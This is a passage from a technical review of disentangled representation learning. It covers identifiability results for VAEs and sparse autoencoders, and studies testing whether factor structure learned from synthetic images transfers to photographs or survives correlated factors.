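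Scores on synthetic data are often well above what an arbitrary rotation would give, so VAEs must have some useful bias. The usual explanation was the pressure towards independent latents, but the theorem shows that independence alone cannot single out the true factors. Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, attribute the success to a detail of the encoder instead. Its Gaussian has no covariances between the latents. This pushes the network towards latents that change the image in orthogonal directions. If an image is a vector of pixel values $x$, the condition is

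$$\frac{\partial x}{\partial z_i} \cdot \frac{\partial x}{\partial z_j} = 0 \quad \text{for } i \neq j.$$

One test of this used a beta-VAE with a more flexible encoder distribution, which removes the pressure towards orthogonality but keeps the pressure towards independence. The average DCI score fell from 0.53 to 0.18 on Shapes3D and from 0.19 to 0.10 on dSprites. A more flexible encoder may change training in other ways too, but the drop is hard to explain if the pressure towards independence causes the disentanglement.

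Simon and colleagues also prove that orthogonality makes the factors identifiable, even if they are correlated, as long as every combination of factor values can occur and some technical conditions hold. In their example, the position of a ball on a field can be described by two Cartesian coordinates or by an angle and a distance from the centre, and both descriptions satisfy the orthogonality condition. On a rectangular field, however, the largest distances are possible only towards the corners, so some combinations of distance and angle never occur, and only the Cartesian coordinates meet both requirements. For the same reason, the factors in the earlier example of the dot are its horizontal and vertical position rather than its positions along the two diagonals, since a dot at the end of one diagonal has to be in the middle of the other.

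This result doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem, because its assumptions exclude the theorem's rival models. Rotating a square of factor values directly makes some combinations impossible. Converting the values to Gaussians, rotating them and converting them back keeps the square but generally destroys the orthogonality. Simon and colleagues tested 720 models on artificial data that met the assumptions. They often recovered the factors almost perfectly when they enforced orthogonality, and consistently failed when they did not.

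Real data probably do not fully meet the assumptions, since some combinations of factors, such as baldness and bangs in CelebA, are impossible. Orthogonality is also demanding, and even dSprites meets it only in part. The pixel changes from moving an ellipse sideways and moving it upwards are orthogonal when the ellipse is upright, but not when it is tilted. The theory therefore plausibly explains why VAEs do better on simple synthetic images, but it gives little reason to expect the same on photographs.

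### Pairs and auxiliary variables

Researchers can also rule out the rotated codes by collecting a little more information with the data. *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2020) uses pairs of images that share some factors, without recording which ones. Suppose the object in two images has the same size but a different position. Only one latent differs in the correct code, but both differ in the rotated code, so a learner that explains each pair with as few changes as possible will reject the rotation. The proof requires knowing how many factors changed in each pair, as *On the Generalization of Learned Structured Representations* (2023) notes. Pairs can be much easier to collect than labels. For example, *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (2019) points out that it is easier to photograph different people in the same glasses than to define labels for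 styles of glasses.

Another approach uses an auxiliary variable, which is observed alongside each input and affects the distribution of the factors. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (2019) suggests the time of an observation, or the sound that accompanies an image. Suppose that position has a variance of 1 in the morning and 4 in the afternoon, while size always has a variance of 1. The rotated latents $w_1$ and $w_2$ are independent in the morning, as before. In the afternoon each has a variance of 2.5 and their covariance is (1 − 4)/2 = −1.5, which gives a correlation of −0.6. Requiring the latents to be independent at both times therefore rules out this rotation.

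The general proof, which *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* sketches, compares the data's log density across segments such as morning and afternoon. In segment $\tau$ it is

$$\log p_\tau(x) = \sum_i \big[b_i(s_i) + \lambda_{\tau,i}\, q_i(s_i)\big] + \log|\det J(x)|,$$

where $s_i$ is the value of factor $i$ for the input $x$, the functions $b_i$ and $q_i$ describe the shape of its distribution, and $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the unmixing function. Only the numbers $\lambda_{\tau,i}$ depend on the segment. Subtracting the density of segment 0 therefore removes $J$, and with it the hardest part of the nonlinear problem, and leaves the weighted sum $\sum_i (\lambda_{\tau,i} - \lambda_{0,i})\, q_i(s_i)$. Two models that both fit the data must agree on this sum in every segment. If there are more segments than factors and the segments vary enough, the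 models' values of $q_i(s_i)$ can differ only by a linear transformation, which linear ICA can resolve. The result is each factor up to a function of that factor alone. In the simplest models this function is the square, so the sign is lost.

These guarantees assume ideal conditions. According to *I Don't Need u* (2021), the theory for a VAE with an auxiliary variable requires infinite data, a generative model that can approximate any function, an encoder that can represent the exact distribution of the latents given an image, and training that finds the global optimum. The factors must also behave as the proof assumes, which is hard to check on real data because nobody has recorded the factors.

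### Changes in natural video

The position and size of objects in video are an exception, because they can be read off the objects' outlines. *Towards Nonlinear Disentanglement in Natural Data with Temporal Sparse Coding* (Klindt, Schott and colleagues, 2020) measured how these factors change between nearby frames, using more than 300,000 transitions from YouTube videos and recordings made for self-driving cars. Most changes were tiny, with an occasional large jump. The paper models the change $\Delta_i$ in each factor by a density proportional to $e^{-\lambda|\Delta_i|^\alpha}$, where a smaller $\alpha$ means more small changes and more extreme jumps. A Gaussian has $\alpha = 2$, while the best fit to the video data was about 0.5.

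Klindt and colleagues prove that any $\alpha$ below 2 makes the factors identifiable up to their order and sign, if the factors are independent and the learned model uses the right values of $\alpha$ and $\lambda$. Intuitively, real changes tend to lie along one axis at a time, and a rotated code makes them diagonal. If the object moves by one unit and keeps its size, the exponent in the density is $-\lambda$ in the correct code. In the code rotated by 45 degrees, each latent changes by 0.71, so for $\alpha = 1$ the exponent is $-1.41\lambda$ and the rotated code fits worse. For $\alpha = 2$ the exponent is $-(0.5 + 0.5)\lambda = -\lambda$, and the two codes fit equally well.

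Their method, SlowVAE, adds this assumption to a VAE with $\alpha = 1$. They compared it with Ada-GVAE and PCL, which also train on pairs of images, using the average correlation between each factor and its matching latent, in per cent. On outlines of pedestrians in frames about 0.15 seconds apart, SlowVAE scored 79.6, Ada-GVAE 67.6 and PCL 58.5. SlowVAE had no clear advantage on simple drawn shapes that moved and changed size as objects in the YouTube videos did, where it scored 49.1, Ada-GVAE 48.4 and PCL 51.7. Klindt and colleagues suspect this is partly because the measure handles shape and rotation badly.

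This is better support than most identifiability theorems have, because Klindt and colleagues measured the assumption in natural data. But they measured only position and size, and could not reliably estimate rotation from the outlines. They also found that the factors depend on one another in real video, which violates another assumption of the proof. For example, motion often changes both an object's position and its apparent size. The pedestrian data are also outlines, without the texture, lighting and background that make photographs difficult.

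### Concepts in language models

Sparse autoencoders have the same problem. According to *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a low reconstruction error does not single out one dictionary of directions. Classical theory guarantees recovery if the true directions are nearly orthogonal. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), they are unlikely to be so in large language models, whose features are correlated and whose internal structure is complicated. The paper also describes recent work that retrains the language model together with the autoencoder and forces the directions to be orthogonal. This makes the features easier to recover, but the original model may have had different features from the retrained one.

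*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) calls a sparse autoencoder near-identifiable if repeated training on the same data gives nearly the same directions and nearly the same latents for each input. Researchers can test this without knowing the true features. The common version that keeps the $k$ largest latents fails the test, though changes to its architecture and training loss help considerably. Stability is necessary for recovering the true features but not sufficient, because an autoencoder could fuse "blue" and "square" into one latent on every run.

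*Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea of pairs to text. In one example, "pretty pink round matte frame" becomes "ugly grey round metallic frame", which changes three of the five concepts. If the activation is a linear function of the concepts, subtracting one text's activation from the other's cancels everything that stayed the same. An autoencoder then has to reconstruct only the difference, using as few latents as possible. A language model may have far more concepts than coordinates, but the method avoids this problem because it needs only as many coordinates as there are concepts that vary within pairs, and activations have around a thousand coordinates.

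The proof shows that perfect reconstruction determines the concept changes up to a linear transformation. Mixing the changes would make more latents active on average, so the solution with the fewest active latents is the correct one, up to order and scale. This requires that, for any two concepts, at least one pair differs in one concept but not the other. If politeness and formality always changed together, for example, the method could not separate them. Nobody needs to label which concepts changed, and several may change at once.

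Joshi and colleagues' method often did better than ordinary sparse autoencoders in experiments with several language models and real text data sets. Its guarantee is also more realistic than one that requires nearly orthogonal directions. But the guarantee assumes that concepts are linear in the activations and that their changes vary continuously. The second assumption fits poorly when the concept is a word that is either present or absent. The guarantee also assumes there is a definite list of concepts to recover, which Leask and colleagues' experiments on dictionary size gave reasons to doubt.

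## Does structure learned from simulated images survive on photographs?

No theorem guarantees that a representation learned from simulated images keeps its structure on photographs, so researchers have to test whether it does. The test requires photographs with at least some known factors, so the three main studies all used objects filmed under controlled laboratory conditions. These studies appeared between 2019 and 2024 and trained small VAEs from scratch. Much of the newer work starts from large vision networks already trained on photographs, which makes the earlier results historical.

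### The same scene in three versions

Gondal and colleagues introduced MPI3D and two rendered copies in *On the Transfer of Inductive Bias from Simulation to the Real World*. They had computer models of the robot arm and the objects, so they could render the same scene with the same seven factors and number of images. For the realistic copy, they tuned the materials and camera positions by hand until the renderings were almost indistinguishable from the photographs. For the crude copy, they simplified the scene.

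They trained six VAE methods without supervision, each with five settings and three random seeds, on each of the three versions. This gave 270 models, each with ten latents. All the images were 64 × 64 pixels.

The photographs were the hardest to reconstruct and the crude renderings the easiest. Some of the best models imperfectly separated camera height, background colour, object size and the arm's two joint angles. They did poorly on some shapes, such as the pyramid and the cone, and on some colours, such as olive and brown. Gondal and colleagues suggest that this is because a new camera height or background changes many pixels, while swapping a cone for a pyramid changes few. A VAE trained to reduce its reconstruction error can reduce it more by encoding the large changes.

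They then applied the encoders trained on renderings to the photographs without retraining. MIG was much lower than for models trained and tested on the same version, and the other scores showed a similar pattern. When the latents were decoded, models trained on crude renderings failed completely to reconstruct the photographs. Models trained on realistic renderings almost always reproduced the right background colour, camera height and arm pose, but often the wrong object. Their latents must therefore have carried information about the pose, despite the low MIG. This is possible because the decoder can combine latents, which MIG does not do.

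Choosing a method and its settings in simulation and then retraining on the photographs worked better. Gondal and colleagues picked the combination that scored best on one of the rendered versions, trained it on the photographs, and compared it with a randomly chosen model. They also chose the scores for selection and comparison at random. The selected model scored higher 72% of the time when they selected it on the realistic renderings and 78% when they used the crude ones, compared with 50% by chance. This advantage is much larger than the one Locatello and colleagues found when they reused settings on a different data set, which makes sense because the versions of MPI3D share all their factors and their layout.

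Surprisingly, the crude renderings did at least as well as the realistic ones, though the gap of six percentage points may be noise. Gondal and colleagues warn that the variance between models makes it difficult to draw firm conclusions about the methods, and they had only 30 combinations of method and setting to choose from, with three seeds each. If they picked one winner by each of six scores, a single different winner could produce the whole gap by beating random models 86% of the time instead of 50%, because that 36-point difference averages to six points over six winners.

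The best value of a setting such as $\beta$ probably depends on the number of factors and on how strongly each one changes the picture. These are nearly the same in all three versions, so crude renderings could be good enough for choosing it. Shading and reflections matter more when an encoder is applied to photographs without retraining, which would explain why realism helped with the reconstructions but not with the choice of settings. Gondal and colleagues did not test this explanation.

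### A robot finger and a cube

One weakness of the MPI3D experiment is that its models were only partly disentangled to begin with, so they had little structure to lose. Dittadi, Träuble and colleagues (2020), in *On the Transfer of Disentangled Representations in Realistic Settings*, started from much better models. They simulated a robot finger with three joints next to a cube in a bowl-shaped arena. The seven factors are the three joint angles and the cube's two position coordinates, with 30 values each, the cube's rotation (10 values) and its colour (12 values). This allows

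$$30^5 \times 10 \times 12 \approx 2.9 \text{ billion}$$

combinations, but only about 1.5 billion are physically possible, because the finger cannot pass through the floor or the cube. The factors are therefore not independent, unlike those of MPI3D. The training set has one million rendered images, or about 0.065% of the possible scenes. Dittadi and colleagues also took 1,809 photographs of the real robot and recorded all seven factors for each.

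The small network from earlier studies never captured all the factors of this scene. The cube's rotation and the lowest joint were the hardest to capture, probably because they change few pixels. Dittadi and colleagues replaced it with a much deeper network and trained 1,080 beta-VAEs, using ten seeds for each of 108 combinations of settings. Half of the models learned from pairs of images that differed in one factor, and the rest had no supervision. Only the paired models became highly disentangled, which fits the impossibility theorem, and 29% of them had a DCI score above 0.99. Some of the most disentangled models could even generate physically impossible scenes, in which changing one latent moved the fingertip through the cube.

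To test transfer, Dittadi and colleagues froze each encoder and trained predictors to predict the factors from its latents. They then tested the predictors on images that differed systematically from their training images. They scaled every factor from 0 to 1 and averaged the absolute prediction errors over all factors except colour.

In some tests, the encoder had been trained on images like the test images, but the predictor had not. For example, the predictor was trained only on scenes with a red cube, then tested on scenes with cubes in the other seven colours, all of which were in the encoder's training data. If colour has its own latent, the other latents mean the same for a blue cube as for a red one, so the predictor should still work. If the latents mix colour with position, a change of colour also shifts the predicted position. As expected, more disentangled models had lower errors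 in all three versions of the test. The correlation was strong when the predictor was a set of boosted decision trees and mild when it was a neural network. A plausible reason is that each split in a tree uses only one latent, while a neural network can learn to undo the mixing.

In other tests, the images were also new to the encoder. When the cube was one of four colours absent from the encoder's training set, disentanglement still correlated with lower errors for the trees, but less strongly. On the photographs, the correlation was "minor at best". The argument for disentanglement assumes that each latent still represents the same factor as in training. If the encoder gets a joint angle wrong on a photograph, the predictor receives a wrong value, and separating that value from the others doesn't correct it.

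Adding noise to the training images made a clearer difference. Dittadi and colleagues trained half of their models on images with fine noise in every pixel and broader patches of light and dark. The noise had no effect when the encoder had already been trained on the test images, but it significantly reduced the errors on new colours and photographs. With noise, the predictors located the cube in photographs with an average error on each axis below 5% of its 22-centimetre range, or about 1.1 centimetres. Always guessing the middle would give an average error of 25% if the positions were evenly spread.

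This is a good result for an encoder that had never seen a photograph. However, the error for other factors varied widely, and Dittadi and colleagues had designed the patches to resemble the uneven lighting in the real images, so the method needs some knowledge of the photographs, though no labels. Unlike the MIG scores on MPI3D, the prediction error measures how easily a predictor can read a factor from all the latents together, so it can be low even if no single latent still follows one factor.

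### From drawn shapes to household objects

In the two robot studies, the simulation copied the scene in the photographs. Most people with real images have no such copy, so a representation that transfers from a generic synthetic set to photographs of other objects would be more useful. Dapueto and colleagues tested this kind of transfer from sets such as dSprites to the augmented Coil photographs and RGB-D Objects.

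They introduced a new score for the purpose, the Overlap Multiple Encoding Score (OMES). It uses pairs of images that differ in a single factor. For factor $j$ and latent $h$, the evaluator collects the latent's values for the first and second images of many pairs that differ only in factor $j$, and computes the correlation $\rho_{hj}$ between the two lists. A latent that ignores the factor has the same value for both images, so the correlation is 1. A latent that follows only this factor takes unrelated values, so the correlation is near 0. The strength of the association is therefore

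$$S_{hj} = 1 - |\rho_{hj}|.$$

In a perfectly disentangled representation with one latent per factor, each row and each column of this table contains a single 1 and otherwise zeros. The overlap score measures how close a latent's row comes to this ideal. For latent $h$ and factor $j$, with $n$ factors in total, it is

$$1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\big|S_{hk} - \delta_{kj}\big|,$$

where $\delta_{kj}$ is 1 if $k = j$ and 0 otherwise. It falls when one latent serves several factors. The multiple encoding score makes the same comparison for the factor's column, and falls when several latents share one factor. For each factor the evaluator takes the best value among the latents, or their average. OMES is a weighted average of the two parts, usually with equal weights, over all the factors.

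OMES needs no trained classifier, and it also identifies the latent that follows each factor most closely. But its values are not directly comparable with those of MIG. For the earlier code that rotates position and size by 45 degrees, OMES is 0.5 and MIG is 0. If two images share the size and have independent positions, half of each latent's variance comes from the shared size, so the correlation is 0.5. The same holds for pairs that share the position, so every entry in the table is 0.5, and so is OMES. The overlap score cannot fall below $1/n$, its value when every latent responds fully to every factor.

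Dapueto and colleagues trained 20 models on each source set, using pairs that differed in one factor, and applied them to the photographs. They trained boosted trees to predict each labelled factor, once from all ten latents and once from only the latent that OMES had matched to that factor. Finally, they fine-tuned the encoders on the photographs without labels and repeated the test. The table shows results for Color-dSprites, a version of dSprites with seven colours. Accuracies are percentages, and chance is the accuracy of guessing among equally common values.

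| Factor (number of values) | Chance | Whole representation | One latent | Whole, fine-tuned | One latent, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coil: object (100) | 1.0 | 23.3 | 13.4 | 44.2 | 13.5 |
| Coil: pose (72) | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Coil: rotation of the picture (18) | 5.6 | 34.6 | 11.5 | 47.8 | 13.4 |
| Coil: scale (9) | 11.1 | 38.6 | 33.2 | 46.2 | 30.0 |
| **Coil: average** | 4.8 | 24.5 | 14.9 | 34.9 | 14.6 |
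| RGB-D: category (51) | 2.0 | 86.4 | 36.7 | 88.9 | 38.3 |
| RGB-D: elevation (4) | 25.0 | 63.7 | 48.6 | 65.0 | 47.8 |
| RGB-D: pose (263) | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| **RGB-D: average** | 9.1 | 50.1 | 28.5 | 51.4 | 28.8 |

(The paper's text swaps the numbers of values for rotation and scale. It also lists four elevations for RGB-D Objects, although the original recordings used three camera heights. With three, chance for elevation would be 33.3%.)

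The whole representation predicted most factors far better than chance, but a single latent usually predicted them much less well. On RGB-D Objects, the average accuracy was 50.1% with all ten latents and 28.5% with one. The gap was smaller for transfer from dSprites to Color-dSprites, where accuracy was 68.1% with all the latents and 57.8% with one. Fine-tuning on Coil raised accuracy with the whole representation by about ten points but did not improve it with one latent, so the new information must have been spread over several latents.

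Scale survived best, with 33.2% from one latent against 38.6% from all ten. This is plausible because scale is also a factor in Color-dSprites and looks similar there. Category is a harder test of separation because Color-dSprites has only three shapes, so there is no reason to expect training on it to arrange 51 kinds of household object along one latent.

Pose did not transfer at all. The shapes in Color-dSprites are flat, so an encoder trained on them never had to learn how an object looks from another side. The test is also very strict, because the 263 angles of RGB-D Objects are about 1.4 degrees apart and a prediction off by one step counts as wrong. A measure that gave partial credit for near misses might have detected some information about pose.

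The disentanglement scores confirm that little separation between the factors remained. Before fine-tuning, the models transferred to RGB-D Objects had a DCI score of 7.8% and a MIG of 1.8%, compared with 42.9% and 34.0% for transfer from dSprites to Color-dSprites. The overlap score was 35.7%, slightly above the minimum of 33.3% for three factors. Information about the factors carried over much better than their separation did.

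It is less clear how much of that information comes from the disentangled training. The transfer tables include neither an untrained encoder nor an entangled encoder trained on the same images. Chance is a weak baseline, because almost any ten numbers computed from a photograph would contain some information about the object in it. Colour alone could distinguish many household objects. Colour can't be the whole explanation, since models trained on dSprites predicted the category with 64.3% accuracy from depth maps, which contain no colour. But an untrained network might also preserve some information about shape.

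This doubt is more serious because the results barely changed when Dapueto and colleagues trained the encoder on the Coil photographs instead of Color-dSprites. Average accuracy on RGB-D Objects was 48.3% with the whole representation and 27.8% with one latent, so separation is also lost when the source is photographs. Since two very different training sets gave such similar results, much of the accuracy might also come from something the encoders share, such as their architecture. Testing an untrained encoder would have helped to settle this.

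### How far the three studies agree

In all three studies, encoders trained on other images had trouble with photographs. Gondal and colleagues' result is the most striking because their realistic renderings showed the same objects in the same positions and looked almost identical to the photographs. An encoder can respond very differently to two images that people can hardly tell apart. Dittadi and colleagues' results are more encouraging, but it's hard to say why. They used a larger network, weak supervision and noisy training images, and the MPI3D models differed from theirs in several of these respects at once.

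The evidence is better for transferring a choice of method and settings, but it comes from one scene with independent factors, and this kind of transfer requires a rendered copy of the scene. Tuning a method on dSprites and then training it on photographs of plants is closer to what Locatello and colleagues tested. They found only a small advantage over a random choice.

These results could understate how well current methods work on photographs, because small VAEs blur fine detail and may fail for that reason alone. They could also overstate how well structure transfers to ordinary photographs, because all the target images showed an isolated scene or object with recorded factors. Even RGB-D Objects, the least controlled target dataset, used turntables and fixed camera heights.

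### A real experiment with light

In *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025) repeated the comparison between real and simulated images with newer methods from causal representation learning, which aims to recover both the factors and how they influence one another. They used a closed tunnel with a coloured light source, two rotating polarising filters and a camera. They knew the ground truth because they set all five factors, which are the brightness of the red, green and blue lights and the angles of the two filters. They also built a simulator that produces a similar image from the same five numbers, but without lamp flicker or sensor noise.

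Gamella and colleagues trained three methods separately on the real and the simulated data. For contrastive CRL, which compares data from before and after changes to individual factors, the average correlation between the factors and the matching latents was 0.891 on simulated images but 0.285 on real ones. On real images, its estimates of how the factors influence one another also differed widely between five random seeds. They attribute the drop to noise, since the method assumes that the same factors always produce the same image.

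The other two methods show no such gap, because they had already failed on the simulated data. One, which learns from several simultaneous measurements of the same scene, recovered the colours of the light but not the filter angles, with little difference between real and simulated images. The other, CITRIS, learns from sequences in which individual factors change. Its average $R^2$ between each factor and its matching latents (where 1 means perfect prediction) was 0.12 on simulated data and 0.09 on real data.

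The images contained the information, since an ordinary network trained with labels could predict all five factors. Gamella and colleagues checked their code on the methods' original synthetic data and searched widely for good settings, but they could not rule out that another architecture or more data would have helped. Their experiment gives one clear example of a method that works in simulation but fails on the real equivalent, and two examples of methods that work on their developers' synthetic data but not on somebody else's. As they point out, success in the tunnel would have been less informative, because a method can pass this simple test and still fail on more complicated real data.

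Because photographs with known factors are still scarce, some researchers are trying to make simulations more realistic instead. *CausalVerse* (2025), for example, offers about 200,000 images and three million video frames from detailed simulations of scenes such as traffic and robots at work. More realistic simulations could narrow the gap to real data, but the results on MPI3D suggest they may not close it.

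### Starting from a pretrained network

Another approach is to give the VAE features from a pretrained network instead of pixels. In *Disentangled representations of microscopy images*, Dapueto, Pastore and colleagues (2025) passed each image through DINO, a large vision network trained on unlabelled photographs. DINO turns an image into 768 numbers, which a VAE then compresses into ten latents. They trained the VAE on Texture-dSprites, a version of dSprites with colours and textures, and fine-tuned it on microscope images of plankton, yeast and human cells.

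These microscope images have no factor labels, so the researchers recomputed the disentanglement scores on Texture-dSprites after fine-tuning. OMES started at 55% with both DINO's features and raw pixels. It fell to between 51% and 54% with DINO's features, and to between 31% and 49% with raw pixels, depending on the microscope images. DCI also fell less with DINO's features, but it started lower, at 44% compared with 62% for raw pixels. After fine-tuning on two of the four microscope sets, the raw-pixel models still had the higher DCI score.

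These scores show that fine-tuning did not destroy the structure the model had learned on drawn shapes, but that structure may not apply to plankton. For example, a latent could encode only texture in Texture-dSprites and still mix texture with lighting in a microscope image.

One set of plankton images allowed a more direct check because it came with outlines of the organisms. Dapueto, Pastore and colleagues calculated each organism's area and compared it with the latent that tracked scale in Texture-dSprites. The correlation was −0.91, where the minus sign only means that the latent decreases as area increases. The correlation between the colour latent and the average amount of red was −0.72, and the correlation for shape was weaker. The area result is good evidence that scale carried over to real images, although it does not prove that the latent encodes only scale.

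Classification was less accurate from the interpretable latents than from DINO's features. A neural network classifier identified the ten kinds of plankton in that set with 94.6% accuracy from the fine-tuned latents, compared with 99.5% from DINO's features. On a harder plankton set, the figures were 63.2% and 97.2%. Part of the loss must come from compressing 768 numbers into ten, so disentanglement can't account for all of it.

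Researchers have also tested the reverse transfer, taking large vision networks that learned mainly from photographs and looking for factors directly in their features on synthetic images, where the factors are known. According to *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026), DINOv3 and two versions of CLIP, a network trained to match images with text, represent each factor of dSprites and MPI3D along a few nearly orthogonal directions.

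*Towards a Unified Representation Evaluation Framework Beyond Downstream Tasks* (2025) tests whether changing one property of a colour alters the prediction of another. DINO separated hue, saturation and brightness well, but I-JEPA and a vision transformer trained with labels did so poorly. Training on photographs is therefore not enough to make a network separate even these simple properties.

A successful prediction from such a network can mislead in the same way as the accuracies in Dapueto and colleagues' transfer tables. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) examines linear probes, which predict a factor as a weighted sum of a network's features. If a network computes enough different features, some weighted sum will approximate almost any smooth factor, even if the network has learned nothing. In the paper's simulation with two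 known factors, an untrained network about 100 features wide already allowed nearly perfect prediction.

They therefore also predict the features from the factors. The resulting $R^2$ is the share of the features' variance that the factors explain linearly. In the simulation with 1,024 features, this share was about 0.2 for the untrained network, 0.78 for trained networks, and 0.99 when training also penalised large weights. Ordinary probes predicted the factors almost perfectly from all of these networks, so they could not distinguish between them.

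Kutluozen and colleagues then applied their tests to pretrained vision networks, using drawings with known factors and, for two of the networks, the photographs in CelebA. The pretrained networks had more of this structure than random ones, but far less than they would have if the labelled factors dominated their features. This suggests that training on photographs organises the features to some extent around factors people recognise. A low score is harder to interpret on CelebA than on drawings, because much of the variance in a network's features may come from lighting and head angle, which CelebA does not label. A factor that follows a curve instead of a straight line also scores low.

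Sparse autoencoders trained on vision networks also need an untrained baseline. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, tested them on the features of CLIP and DINOv2. They matched each human-annotated attribute, such as a bird's striped belly, with a small group of latents active for the same images. They then used pairs of synthetic images that differed only in that attribute to check whether the matched latents switched on when it appeared and off when it disappeared.

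Only these two of the scores Klotz and colleagues tried reliably distinguished trained autoencoders from untrained ones. The two scores generally agreed, except on dictionary size. Larger dictionaries matched the annotations better, partly because they offer more latents to choose from, but their matched latents often responded less reliably to the edited images. Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate-sized dictionaries, which they would not have chosen from the annotations alone.

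## Which simplifications in synthetic data matter once they are dropped?

Photographs differ from the standard synthetic images in many ways, so when a method fails on photographs, it is hard to tell which difference caused the failure. Dropping one simplification while keeping the rest makes the cause easier to identify. Researchers have separately dropped the assumptions that the factors are independent, that every combination of factor values appears in the data, and that the images depend only on the factors.

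### Correlated factors

Tall people tend to have long feet, although either measurement could change without the other. Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020), in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, use this example to explain why a model that sees only correlated data might store both factors in one latent for overall size. They also prove that when factors are correlated, a model whose prior has independent latents, such as a standard VAE, can fit the data perfectly only if it is entangled. A disentangled one generates some combinations of factors too often and others too rarely.

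Suppose position and size are standard Gaussians with a correlation of 0.8. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives two latents with variances of 1.8 and 0.2 and a covariance of 0, so after rescaling they match the prior exactly. A model that keeps position and size separate loses at least their mutual information,

$$-\tfrac12\log_2(1-0.8^2) \approx 0.74 \text{ bits per image.}$$

When the factors are correlated, the data favour a rotated version over the true factors, whereas with independent factors they favoured neither. However, this advantage of 0.74 bits is small compared with the reconstruction loss over thousands of pixels, so the other biases of a VAE might still outweigh it.

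To find out, Träuble and colleagues sampled training images so that one pair of factors $c_1, c_2$ was correlated. With both factors scaled to run from 0 to 1, the probability of a combination was

$$p(c_1, c_2) \propto \exp\left(-\frac{(c_1 - c_2)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

A smaller $\sigma$ means a stronger correlation. The most extreme mismatch, with one factor at 0 and the other at 1, is about 3 times less likely than a perfect match when $\sigma = 0.7$, 23 times less likely when $\sigma = 0.4$, and about 270,000 times less likely when $\sigma = 0.2$.

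They made five such data sets from Shapes3D, dSprites and MPI3D, and trained the same six VAE methods as Locatello and colleagues, using six settings per method and five seeds per setting. That made 180 models for each combination of data set and correlation strength, or 2,880 in all. They also trained 1,380 models with weak supervision, for a total of 4,260.

To measure how entangled a pair of factors was, they trained boosted trees to predict each factor from the latents and noted how important each latent was. They linked a factor to a latent if that latent's importance for the factor exceeded a threshold, and recorded the highest threshold at which the two factors were connected through shared latents. A higher threshold means more entanglement. The table shows the average for the correlated pair, with the median for the other pairs in brackets.

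| Correlated pair | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.4 | σ = 0.7 | No correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D: object size and viewing angle | 0.38 (0.09) | 0.26 (0.09) | 0.13 (0.09) | 0.08 (0.08) |
| dSprites: rotation and horizontal position | 0.17 (0.13) | 0.16 (0.13) | 0.14 (0.13) | 0.11 (0.13) |
| MPI3D: the two joint angles | 0.20 (0.16) | 0.19 (0.16) | 0.17 (0.15) | 0.16 (0.15) |

With all six methods, the correlated pair became more entangled as the correlation grew. In the Shapes3D model with the best DCI score at $\sigma = 0.2$, one latent changed size and angle together along the line of correlation, and another changed them across it, much like the rotated Gaussians. The effect was far smaller on dSprites and MPI3D, perhaps because unsupervised models are already less disentangled there.

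### Why the usual scores missed it

Träuble and colleagues found no clear trend in the standard disentanglement scores as the correlation grew stronger, whether they computed the scores on correlated or independent samples. One reason is that the scores average over all the factors, and only one of the 15 pairs formed by the six factors of Shapes3D was correlated. When they scored just the two correlated factors, DCI tracked the entanglement, but the other scores showed a weak trend or none. The BetaVAE score could not be expected to track it, since even a linear mixture of the factors can get a perfect score.

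When factors are correlated, MIG can rank an entangled code above a disentangled one. In the earlier example with two colours and two sizes, the code "colour; size" had a MIG of 1 and the code "colour; whether colour equals size" had 0.5. Suppose that the two bits agree in 90% of the images, so that small objects are usually red and large ones usually blue. Each factor then carries 0.53 bits of information about the other. In the first code, the second most informative latent for each factor carries 0.53 bits about it, so MIG falls to 0.47. In the second code, the latent "whether colour equals size" still carries no information about either factor alone. The gap is 1 for colour and 0.53 for size, so MIG rises to 0.77. The entangled code now scores higher, and its latents are also independent, as the VAE's prior requires.

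An evaluator can rank the two codes correctly by scoring them on images with independent factors, but this requires control over the data. *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2024) instead defines disentanglement differently. Each latent must be sufficient, which means it keeps all the information about its factor, and minimal, which means it keeps nothing else about the image. A latent for size may then predict colour, as long as it does so only because size predicts colour. In the paper's experiments, a measure based on this definition worked with both independent and dependent factors, while existing measures failed with dependent ones, though the new measure still needs labels for the factors.

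The standard scores do fall when enough factors are correlated. Roth, Ibrahim and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support*, correlated up to three pairs at once with $\sigma = 0.1$, and also correlated one factor with all the others. They computed DCI on test images with independent factors. On Shapes3D, the median for a beta-VAE was 70.7% without correlation, 71.6% with one correlated pair and 37.1% with three. Only the three-pair case affects all six factors, which fits the explanation that averaging hides a single bad pair. On dSprites, though, one pair lowered the median from 32.2% to 9.5%.

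### Repairing the correlated pair

Träuble and colleagues found that a few labels could often separate the pair after training. They fitted a linear regression from the two entangled latents to the two true factors, then replaced the latents with its predictions. On Shapes3D, labelling 100 images, about 0.02% of the dataset, lowered the entanglement of size and viewing angle from 0.38 to 0.17 at $\sigma = 0.2$, and from 0.26 to 0.10 at $\sigma = 0.4$. But somebody has to know which factors are correlated and label them, and the regression fails if more than two latents encode the pair or if a factor, such as colour, has no natural order. A small neural network trained on 1,000 labels helped in such cases, though it lowered the entanglement of colour and viewing angle only from 0.25 to 0.20.

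Weak supervision worked better. Träuble and colleagues trained on pairs of images that differed in one randomly chosen factor, without labeling which one. They kept the correlation intact, so if only the size changed, the new size still had to be likely for that viewing angle. The change was usually small, but because only size changed, it was enough to rule out a rotated code. Many of these models had a perfect DCI score regardless of how strong the correlation was.

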